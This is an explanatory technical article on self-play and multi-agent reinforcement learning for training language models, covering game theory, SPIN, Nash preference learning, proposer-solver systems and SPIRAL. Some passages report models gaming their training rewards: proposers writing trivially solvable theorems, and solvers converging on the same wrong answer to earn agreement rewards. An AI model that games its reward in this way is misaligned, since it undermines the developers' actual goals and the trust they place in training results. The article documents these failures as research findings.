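# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and self-play fine-tuning of language models

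## What is self-play training, and which problems did it have before language models?

Self-play trains a computer program at a game by having it play with or against copies of itself. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs act in a shared environment and each adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. Since 2023, researchers have applied self-play to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. For example, two copies of one model might haggle over a pile of coins, and training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces, based on the outcome. Researchers call a model an agent when it acts as a player or team member. An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, "policy" usually refers to its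 weights.

Self-play is much older than language models. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached master level at backgammon by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then from self-play. AlphaGo Zero, a year later, used self-play alone. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is trained in much the same way, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. A neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. Training then moves the proposals towards the moves the search ranked highest, and the estimates towards the actual results. Backgammon and Go are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games self-play finds an equilibrium if it converges, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues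 (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, and it has produced superhuman players. It has worked much less well in other settings, and even in Go it has had some failures.

### One training step

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect (act selfishly). They left out the game's name and called the moves A and B because the models had probably read about the game. In each round, a program called the game engine sends each copy of the model the rules and the results so far. The engine then extracts the chosen letter from each copy's reply, looks up the payoffs and starts the next round. At the end, each player has a return, the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually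 counting slightly less.

The learning comes after many such games. The trainer compares each return with a baseline, meaning the return one would have expected. The difference is the advantage. Piche and colleagues play several games from the same random seed, so that chance events are identical, and take the average of the other games as the baseline for each one. Suppose four such games bring returns of 10, 6, 6 and 2. The first has a baseline of 14/3, or about 4.7, and so an advantage of about +5.3. The last has an advantage of about −5.3 and the middle two have none. Training makes the opening reply of the first game more likely, makes that of the last game less likely and leaves the others alone. Later rounds get the same treatment, with returns counted from that round on. In symbols, the weights $\theta^i$ of agent $i$ move in the direction

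$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^i_t \, \nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the agent gave to its action $a^i_t$ in situation $s_t$, $A^i_t$ is the advantage, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. Nothing in this formula refers to the other player's payoff. In self-play both players also share the weights, so the update that improves one player changes its opponent as well.

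### The game in symbols

The usual mathematical description is the Markov game, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of possible actions for each agent, a reward function $r^i$ for each agent, a rule $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ for the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, and a distribution $\mu$ over starting states. Given everyone's policies $\pi$, agent $i$ has the expected return

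$$J^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

With a single agent, this is a Markov decision process, the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning. When players hold private information, such as cards, each policy can use only what its own player has seen.

An action for a language model can be defined as either a single token or a whole reply. In *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games*, Liu, Sun and Li (2024) use a single token, which is a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The state is then the conversation so far, each action adds a token to it, and a special end token passes the turn to the other player. Treating the whole reply as the action fits the game engine better, because the engine reacts only to finished replies. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm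 is a sum over tokens. The two definitions therefore produce the same update if every token in a reply gets the same advantage. The updates can differ if tokens get different advantages, for example when a trainer wants to reward the sentence that won a negotiation but not the greeting before it.

### Conflict, common interest and the mixture

Liu and colleagues sort two-player games by how the players' returns relate. In a zero-sum game, the returns add up to zero. Matching pennies is the smallest example. Each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins if the coins match, while the column player wins if they differ. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

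| Zero-sum | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In a common-interest game, both players always receive the same payoff. Hu and colleagues use a game in which two strangers must each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Two levers are enough to show the structure.

| Common interest | Lever 1 | Lever 2 |
|---|---|---|
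| **Lever 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Lever 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

All games in between are mixed-motive games. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

| Mixed motive | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given, fixed set of other players. In the prisoner's dilemma the best response to cooperation is to defect (0 beats −1), and the best response to defection is also to defect (−2 beats −3). A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which everyone is already playing a best response, so that no player gains by changing alone. Writing $\pi^{-i}$ for the policies of the other players, the condition for an equilibrium $\pi^*$ is

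$$J^i(\pi^{i,*}, \pi^{-i,*}) \ge J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i,*}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi^i.$$

Matching pennies has one equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with equal odds. The lever game has an equilibrium at each lever, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to prefer one. Equilibrium selection is the question of which one the players reach. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players would be better off if they both cooperated. Games with that property are called social dilemmas. Repeating the game endlessly adds equilibria because players can punish and reward each other. Foerster and colleagues cite the folk theorem, a classical result that the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. In one, both players always defect and each receives −2 per round.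 In another, both play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, and each receives −1 per round.

### Learning against someone who is also learning

If the opponent's policy never changes, the opponent is part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon, and the learner has an ordinary single-agent problem. In independent training, each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as fixed, even though they are all learning. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), this assumption is correct when the opponents are frozen but false when all the agents change at once during training.

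Q-learning, an older method, keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. It provably finds the best policy under suitable conditions, one of which is that the environment follows fixed rules. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) explain in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* that this condition fails when an agent's environment includes other learners. The guarantee therefore no longer applies. In matching pennies, for example, if the column player plays heads more often, the row player learns to play heads, the column player then learns to play tails, and the cycle continues. When Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners on the repeated version with exact gradients, none of the 50 runs ended with the players choosing heads and tails with equal probability. The players ended up close to fixed patterns, which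 any opponent who knew the pattern could beat.

### Learning to defect

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) studied Q-learners that used either lookup tables or small recurrent networks. All learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but learning was much harder against another learner. Later work, including that of Piche and colleagues, cites these experiments as early evidence that small networks drift into permanent defection. Waltman and Kaymak describe an earlier experiment in which learners without memory of past rounds always ended up defecting.

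Foerster and colleagues trained independent learners on this game using policies with only five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Across 50 runs, the learners averaged −1.98 per round, where −2 is unbroken mutual defection. Independent learners with neural networks also failed to cooperate in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. Any coin earns a player one point, but taking one in the other player's colour makes that player lose two. The learners took every coin they could reach, which gives both players an expected score of zero.

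This happens even though the repeated game has cooperative equilibria, because early in training neither player reliably punishes or rewards the other's moves. Against a partner whose next move does not depend on one's own, defection earns a higher reward in every round. Once both players defect, a player that cooperates alone lowers its own reward. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this for Q-learning by showing that when both copies act uniformly at random, permanent defection is the only policy consistent with its own value estimates.

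Self-play often leads to defection, but not always. Waltman and Kaymak prove that memoryless Q-learners that almost never explore, and that remember only the latest payoff of each action, can settle on cooperation under one exploration rule. The gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection must exceed twice what a player loses by cooperating alone when the other defects. With the payoffs in the table above, the gain is 1 and the threshold is 2, so these learners would defect. Bertrand and colleagues show that starting values can also decide which equilibrium self-play reaches. Their players remember one round and start with inflated estimates of the value of cooperation. They begin by defecting, but when the estimated value of mutual defection falls below the inflated estimate, they try cooperating. They end with a policy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players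 made the same move last time. The two players are copies sharing one table of estimates, so without random exploration they always switch together and neither is left cooperating alone. The proof also covers a small amount of exploration.

### Conventions that fail with strangers

Self-play still goes wrong in common-interest games, where players have no temptation to defect. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colour or rank, and try to play the cards in the right order, for a top score of 25. Copies that train together can attach any meaning to a hint, and the resulting code works perfectly between them. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean that the partner should play the first card from the left.

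Hu and colleagues tested how well agents trained by self-play cooperate with partners they did not train with. They trained twelve agents with the same self-play method, varying only the network's design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners, but 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pairing, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other interpreted it as "play your second".

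One remedy, other-play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so the agents can't build a code around a particular colour. This raised the score between agents trained separately to 15.32 and barely lowered the score between agents trained together. Training the agents to also predict whether a card was playable raised the score between separately trained agents to 22.07. With the prediction task but without other-play, that score was 17.65, so the failure to coordinate with unfamiliar agents depends a good deal on the details of training.

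In a test with people, twenty members of a board game club each played one game with a self-play agent and one with an other-play agent. They averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. The self-play agent was one of the better ones, scoring 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Its score with similar agents was evidently a poor predictor of its score with people.

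### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Programs trained by self-play can be exploitable even in two-player zero-sum games, where idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium and no opponent can gain against equilibrium play. A program's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it compared with equilibrium play. Nobody can compute this exactly for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, but training an opponent that beats a program shows that its exploitability is not zero.

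Wang and colleagues did this to KataGo. They froze the program and trained an adversary in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, but it could query KataGo's network while searching for a move. With less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group, though it played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Searching longer helped KataGo only in part, and the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

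The adversary had a large advantage because it could practice without limit against a frozen opponent. But its strategy also worked on other strong Go programs that it had never played, and human experts learned to use it without a computer, so the weakness was not limited to one network.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and none made the program robust. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training, and the updated program no longer lost to the original adversary, but a little further training brought that adversary's win rate back up from 0 to 92 percent. Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a program that beat all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one won 81 percent of games against it with under 5 percent of the defender's computation, at a moderate level of search.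 Replacing the type of neural network did not help either. Tseng and colleagues name self-play itself as a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and its own way of judging positions is unlikely to discover what both of them overlook.

### Do human-like habits protect a language model?

The agents in most of these experiments started from nothing, but a language model starts with behaviour it has already learned. Liu and colleagues describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, as copying the behaviour of an average speaker. Later training adds habits of politeness and helpfulness. If inflated expectations of the reward for cooperating can steer Q-learners away from defection, a model that already tends to cooperate, and has already learned what retaliation is, may start at a point from which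 further learning leads to cooperation. Language may also help with conventions. People who have lost each other in a city often manage to meet because some places stand out to both of them. Hu and colleagues' levers had no names or similar cues, whereas two models trained on much the same text share many associations.

The argument against relying on these habits is that they are only a starting point. Training reinforces whatever raises an agent's own return, so if defection earns a higher return against the current partner, each update makes cooperation a little less likely. In the most direct test so far, Piche and colleagues found that every model they trained on the iterated prisoner's dilemma began above the payoff of mutual defection and then drifted down to it. These were open models in two-player games, so other models or other training could produce different outcomes. Still, the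 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that good habits are enough.

The argument from habits is even weaker for exploitability. A model that cooperates with everyone is an easy target, and politeness doesn't stop an attacker from practising against a frozen copy of it. Pre-training exposes a model to far more varied behaviour than KataGo encountered in training, but during self-play the model trains only against itself, as KataGo did.

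## What are the different methods called self-play?

Researchers who train language models use "self-play" for four procedures that share little beyond a model learning from its own output. They differ in who the players are, what reward each player receives and where training ends up. These differences determine which of the older problems (a poor equilibrium, exploitability and defection) can arise.

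| Procedure | Players | Payoff | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SPIN) | A new model and its previous version | Telling reference answers from the old version's answers | At the reference data |
| Preference game | Two copies answering the same prompt | The chance that a judge prefers one's answer | At a Nash equilibrium, in theory |
| Proposer and solver | A role that sets problems and a role that solves them | Difficulty for one, correctness for the other | No guaranteed end point |
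| Game with rules | Agents that respond to each other's moves | The result under the rules | Depends on the game |

### Learning to tell reference answers from one's own

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, comes from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It starts with a model that has already trained to imitate a set of reference answers, and tries to get more out of the same set. In each round, the current model writes its own answer $y'$ to a prompt $x$, and a new version learns to tell $y'$ from the reference answer $y$. The new version minimises the loss

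$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the new version, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the probability under the old one, and $\lambda$ controls how far the model moves in one round. SPIN needs no separate judge, because the ratio of new to old probability serves as the score. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the new version makes the reference answer twice as likely and the old model's answer half as likely. The expression inside $\ell$ is then $\log 4$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. In the next round the new version becomes the opponent.

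The process stops once the old version's answers follow the same distribution as the reference data. Then $y$ and $y'$ are two draws from one distribution, and no score can favour one over the other on average. The expression inside $\ell$ averages zero whatever the new weights are, and because $\ell$ curves upwards, any spread around zero only raises the loss. The best move is to change nothing. If the two distributions still differ, Chen and colleagues prove that for some $\lambda$ a change would lower the loss. With perfect optimisation, the new probabilities are proportional to

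$$p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

so $\lambda = 1$ would reach the reference data in a single round and a larger $\lambda$ would go only part of the way.

A model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. Further ordinary imitation training on the same data added less than a point, so the comparison with old answers did help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of answers limits the result. They describe the reference answers as human, but the dataset consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the limit here was set by those models' writing.

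The three older problems barely arise here, because the opponent is frozen and never responds to a move, the target is fixed in advance, and the players have nothing to share or take from each other.

### Competing to write the preferred answer

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences by asking people which of two answers is better and fitting a reward model, which gives each answer a single score $r$. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that $y$ beats $y'$ depends only on the difference $r(y) - r(y')$, much as Elo ratings predict chess results. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the score with a preference model that looks at both answers and estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each earns the probability that its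 answer wins. These payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant. The goal is the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The two approaches give different results when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of readers rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each reader's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of readers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts a tie for every pair.

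A model that always answers A loses two thirds of comparisons to a rival that always answers C. The Nash equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, and no rival can win more than half of its comparisons against this mixture on average. A rival that always answers A wins half of its comparisons when the model answers A, two thirds when it answers B and one third when it answers C, which averages to one half. The same average holds for a rival that always answers B or always answers C.

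If the groups are instead 34, 33 and 33 percent of readers, A scores slightly higher than the others, so a model trained to maximise the score answers A every time. If the extra percentage point moves to the second group, the model answers B every time. The equilibrium barely changes. In the first case, its probabilities for A, B and C are 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. Munos and colleagues argue from a similar example that the equilibrium better reflects a divided population. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found such circular preferences in human data.

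To reach the equilibrium, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use the update

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice the model writes several answers to each prompt, a small preference model compares them, and training moves the log-probability of each answer by about $\eta$ times its win rate minus one half. An answer that wins half the time stays where it is.

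Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from $T$ rounds approaches equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, but they prove nothing similar for the last policy, the one a developer would want to use. In the example, the policy can cycle, as in matching pennies, because leaning towards A makes C more successful, leaning towards C makes B more successful, and leaning towards B makes A more successful again. Munos and colleagues avoid storing old policies by training against a blend of the current model and the initial one. They prove that the last policy converges, but only for policies stored as a table, and only to the equilibrium of a game with a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

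Wu and colleagues' method raised one model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by more than 11 points, to 28.53 percent, on a benchmark that corrects for answer length. The training signal came from a preference model with only 0.4 billion weights, so any equilibrium was based on that model's preferences and not necessarily on people's. *S-SPPO* (2026) identifies another weakness, that the size of the preference margin does not reflect how similar the two answers are in meaning.

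The main risk in a preference game is that the model becomes exploitable, like the model that always answers A. The two copies can't defect, because they have no joint gain to lose. It matters little which equilibrium they reach, since all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same payoff.

### Setting problems and solving them

The methods above need a supply of prompts, but in *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write its own exercises. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and an interpreter computes the output. As solver, it predicts the output, or works out a missing input or program, and the interpreter checks its answer.

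The solver earns a reward for being correct. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns a reward of 0.875, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved always or never earns zero. The zeros make sense because many of these systems train the solver with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem as the baseline. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from that problem. The formula gives the highest reward to problems the solver hardly ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say that moderately difficult tasks earn the most.

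*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two separate copies of a model, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that answers them, without using an interpreter. It treats the solver's most common answer to a question as the correct one. If a share $s$ of the solver's answers match that answer, the proposer's reward is the smaller of $s$ and $1 - s$, which is largest when $s$ is one half, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.

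Both systems made large early gains. Zhao and colleagues raised average maths scores by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-weight model and 15.2 points for its coding variant, although all the exercises involved code. Huang and colleagues report a 6.49-point gain in maths for a 4-billion-weight model.

### How proposer and solver collapse

The gains often don't last. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on a 4-billion-weight model, whose average maths score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. With further rounds, R-Zero's scores typically levelled off or fell back towards where they had started. The proposer was writing questions that looked new but needed the same calculation, such as turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels, and a penalty on similar wording didn't catch them. R-Diverse compares the programs that would solve the questions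 and keeps a record of earlier rounds. With these changes, the score reached 52.6 after five rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that the proposer's variety stalls early, and that maintaining it improves an 8-billion-weight solver by 4.4 points on average.

A proposer can also make problems hard in useless ways. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proposer wrote easier theorems related to about 3,300 target theorems. When its reward depended only on the solve rate, over 80 percent of its statements eventually had conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10 percent of the targets. The solver received more solvable problems than before, but these did little to help it prove the targets.

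The remedy was a third role, the guide, which scores each problem for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, the guided 7-billion-weight model had solved more targets than a 671-billion-weight model from the same family solved with four attempts per target. This is the best evidence so far of improvement over many rounds, but the guide's contribution was modest. Curves fitted to the results put the eventual solve rate at 67.1 percent with the guide and 65.5 percent without it, and differences of about one point are within the uncertainty of the fit. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more. With neither the targets nor the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

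*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied a more basic failure: training problems without reliable answers. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict program outputs, with or without a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Before training, the model scored about 0.14.

| What the solver earns a reward for | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
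|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.71 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Agreement among its own answers | 0.67 | 0.002 to 0.007 |

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement soon gave the same wrong answer in all sixteen attempts and received the full reward. A proposer whose reward depends on the true outputs then also earns close to its maximum, because the solver is nearly always wrong. This is a poor equilibrium, much like the private codes in Hanabi, because both roles earn high rewards through a convention that is useless outside the pair.

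A solver rewarded for correct answers also failed, but because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run. In a toy language where every program has one definite output, that solver stayed near its starting accuracy even without the filter. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their results fit this conclusion, but all come from one small model.

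The filter prevented collapse, but progress stopped late in training, when under 1 percent of proposals were still suitable to train on. Several newer systems therefore bring in outside material. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases questions on web pages and raised a 4-billion-weight model's overall score from 33.3 to 43.1, compared with 40.6 for R-Zero. *INFUSER* (2026) also draws on documents, and it rewards the proposer according to how much its problems improve the solver. Where no program can check the answers, a judge model has to supply the reward, and its competence limits the gains, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge along with the proposer and solver.

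Of the older problems, only the poor equilibrium clearly returns. The proposer's tricks look a little like defection, but in Bailey and colleagues' experiment the solver still had plenty of problems it could solve. The tricks instead hindered the researchers' goal of proving the target theorems. Exploitability remains possible, because a proposer that repeats itself leaves much of the solver's behaviour untested.

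### Playing a game with rules

In the fourth procedure, agents respond to each other over several turns and are rewarded according to the rules of a game. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a short game of this kind, built around maths problems with known answers. A prover writes a solution. A helpful critic then points out the mistake in a wrong solution without correcting it, or a misleading critic invents a mistake in a right one. The prover must decide whether to revise without knowing which critic it faces. It wins if its final answer is right, and earns a bonus if it was right from the start. The helpful critic wins if the prover corrects a wrong answer, and the misleading critic wins if the prover changes a right answer to a wrong one.

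The prover does best by checking criticism against its own reasoning, because ignoring all criticism would waste good advice and accepting all of it would leave the prover open to the misleading critic. The gains on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, were small. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.4 percent before training, 49.0 after one round and 51.7 after two. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 55.4 to 57.6 and then 56.1. Two rounds are too few to show whether this kind of training keeps working.

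All three older problems can arise in games with rules, depending on the payoffs. In zero-sum games, such as those used to train the model SPIRAL, the main worry is exploitability, while in cooperative games it is private conventions. Bargaining and other mixed-motive games can have all three problems at once.

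## Does playing zero-sum games against itself make a model reason better?

Most researchers who train language models on small zero-sum games mainly hope that planning moves and guessing what an opponent holds will also make a model better at mathematics and science questions. Small models with little earlier training do score much higher on such questions afterwards. However, other training data can produce most of this gain, and models that have already learned to reason gain only a few points.

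Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, made an early attempt with a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without noticing. The defender wins by announcing the right word, and loses by guessing wrong or saying the word unknowingly. A program can decide the winner by searching the defender's replies for the word, so the game needs no human judge. The models had 7 and 13 billion weights and could not reliably follow the rules, so the researchers first trained them to imitate the winner's moves in games that GPT-4 had played. Each model then played many games against a copy of itself and learned from the stored results. After three rounds, its scores had risen on a broad range of reasoning tests.

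### SPIRAL's training loop

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained the model on three games, updating it after every batch. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board. In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip, receives one of three cards, and can then bet one more chip or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade goods that they value differently. The game is zero-sum because the player whose holdings gain more value wins.

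The model plays both sides with the same weights, and the prompt states which side it is on. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning followed by a move, and the game engine uses only the move. Rewards come only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts the probability of every reply from both sides, including the reasoning, according to the reply's advantage.

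The baseline needs some care here. The two rewards always cancel, so the average return over both seats is zero however well or badly the model plays. If the first mover usually wins, zero is a poor prediction for either seat. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average for each game $G$ and seat $p$, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\, R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

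where $R_p$ is the seat's return and $\alpha$ is 0.95. Suppose the first mover wins 70 percent of games and no game ends in a draw. The first mover's expected return is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the second mover's is −0.4.

| Seat | Expected return | Advantage after a win | Advantage after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover | +0.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| Second mover | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 |

An unexpected win counts for more than an expected one. With a baseline of zero, every win would count as +1 and every loss as −1. Over infinitely many games, the average update would be the same either way, because adding a constant to all of one seat's advantages cancels out. In a batch of 128 samples it does not cancel exactly, and the first mover's replies would get an average advantage of +0.4 regardless of their quality.

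### Thinking collapse

When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, often just a move such as "bet". Maths accuracy fell from 35 to 12 percent around step 150. The updates first varied widely in size and then became tiny, so the model kept giving short replies. With the separate baselines, replies stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

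Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to noisy updates. The reward also doesn't directly encourage reasoning, since a winning move earns the same reward with or without analysis before it. In games this small, a fixed way of playing may also win often enough that training doesn't remove it.

### What SPIRAL gained

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks. Six contain maths problems, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games from Qwen3-32B, a larger model that had played against itself.

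| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. Self-play beat imitation on all five models, and none of them was trained on benchmark problems. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to a score of 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point.

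To find out which reasoning habits carried over from games to maths, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of maths solutions. These figures are consistent with such transfer but don't establish it, because any training that gets a base model to reason carefully might strengthen the same habits.

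Liu and colleagues also replaced the self-play partner with a fixed opponent. Training against random moves made the model collapse, and training against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite brought smaller benchmark gains than self-play did, and these soon levelled off. They argue that the model learns to exploit a fixed opponent and then has nothing left to learn. As evidence, they cite its win rate against Gemini, which rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, while the self-play model kept winning 51 or 52 percent of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. These win rates are weak evidence, because a model that was really improving would also start to beat Gemini, and one that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its recent self. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence for self-play.

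### Credit for each turn, and a cooperative game

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started from a version of Qwen3-4B that had already learned to reason at length. It kept tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker but added Mini Hanabi, a small version of the cooperative card game, in which both players earn a point for every correctly played card. It also adapted GRPO to give each turn its own advantage. This is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, minus the average of all such sums for the same player position.

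For example, a player might receive rewards of 1, 0 and 1 over the three turns of one game, and 0 on every turn of a second three-turn game. The sums of rewards from each turn onwards are 2, 1 and 1 in the first game and 0 throughout the second, and the six sums average about 0.67. Subtracting this average gives advantages of +1.33, +0.33 and +0.33 for the turns of the first game and −0.67 for each turn of the second. If all turns in a game shared one advantage, it would be +1 for the first game and −1 for the second, and the last two turns of the first game would get credit for a point scored before them.

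Turn-level credit matters most when rewards arrive during the game, as in Hanabi. When Yuan and colleagues used SPIRAL's method to train on their own three games, the normalised score in Mini Hanabi was 24.9, compared with 54.3 using their own method. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. Training specialists without turn-level credit lowered most of their scores on games they hadn't trained on, but the Kuhn poker specialist scored 13 points higher when moving first in Kuhn poker.

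Yuan and colleagues also tried a single baseline for both player positions. Most scores fell, but they show no sign of thinking collapse, even though the reward included a small bonus for short replies. Unlike SPIRAL's training, theirs penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. Their model also already reasoned before this training. A shared baseline is probably not enough to cause the collapse.

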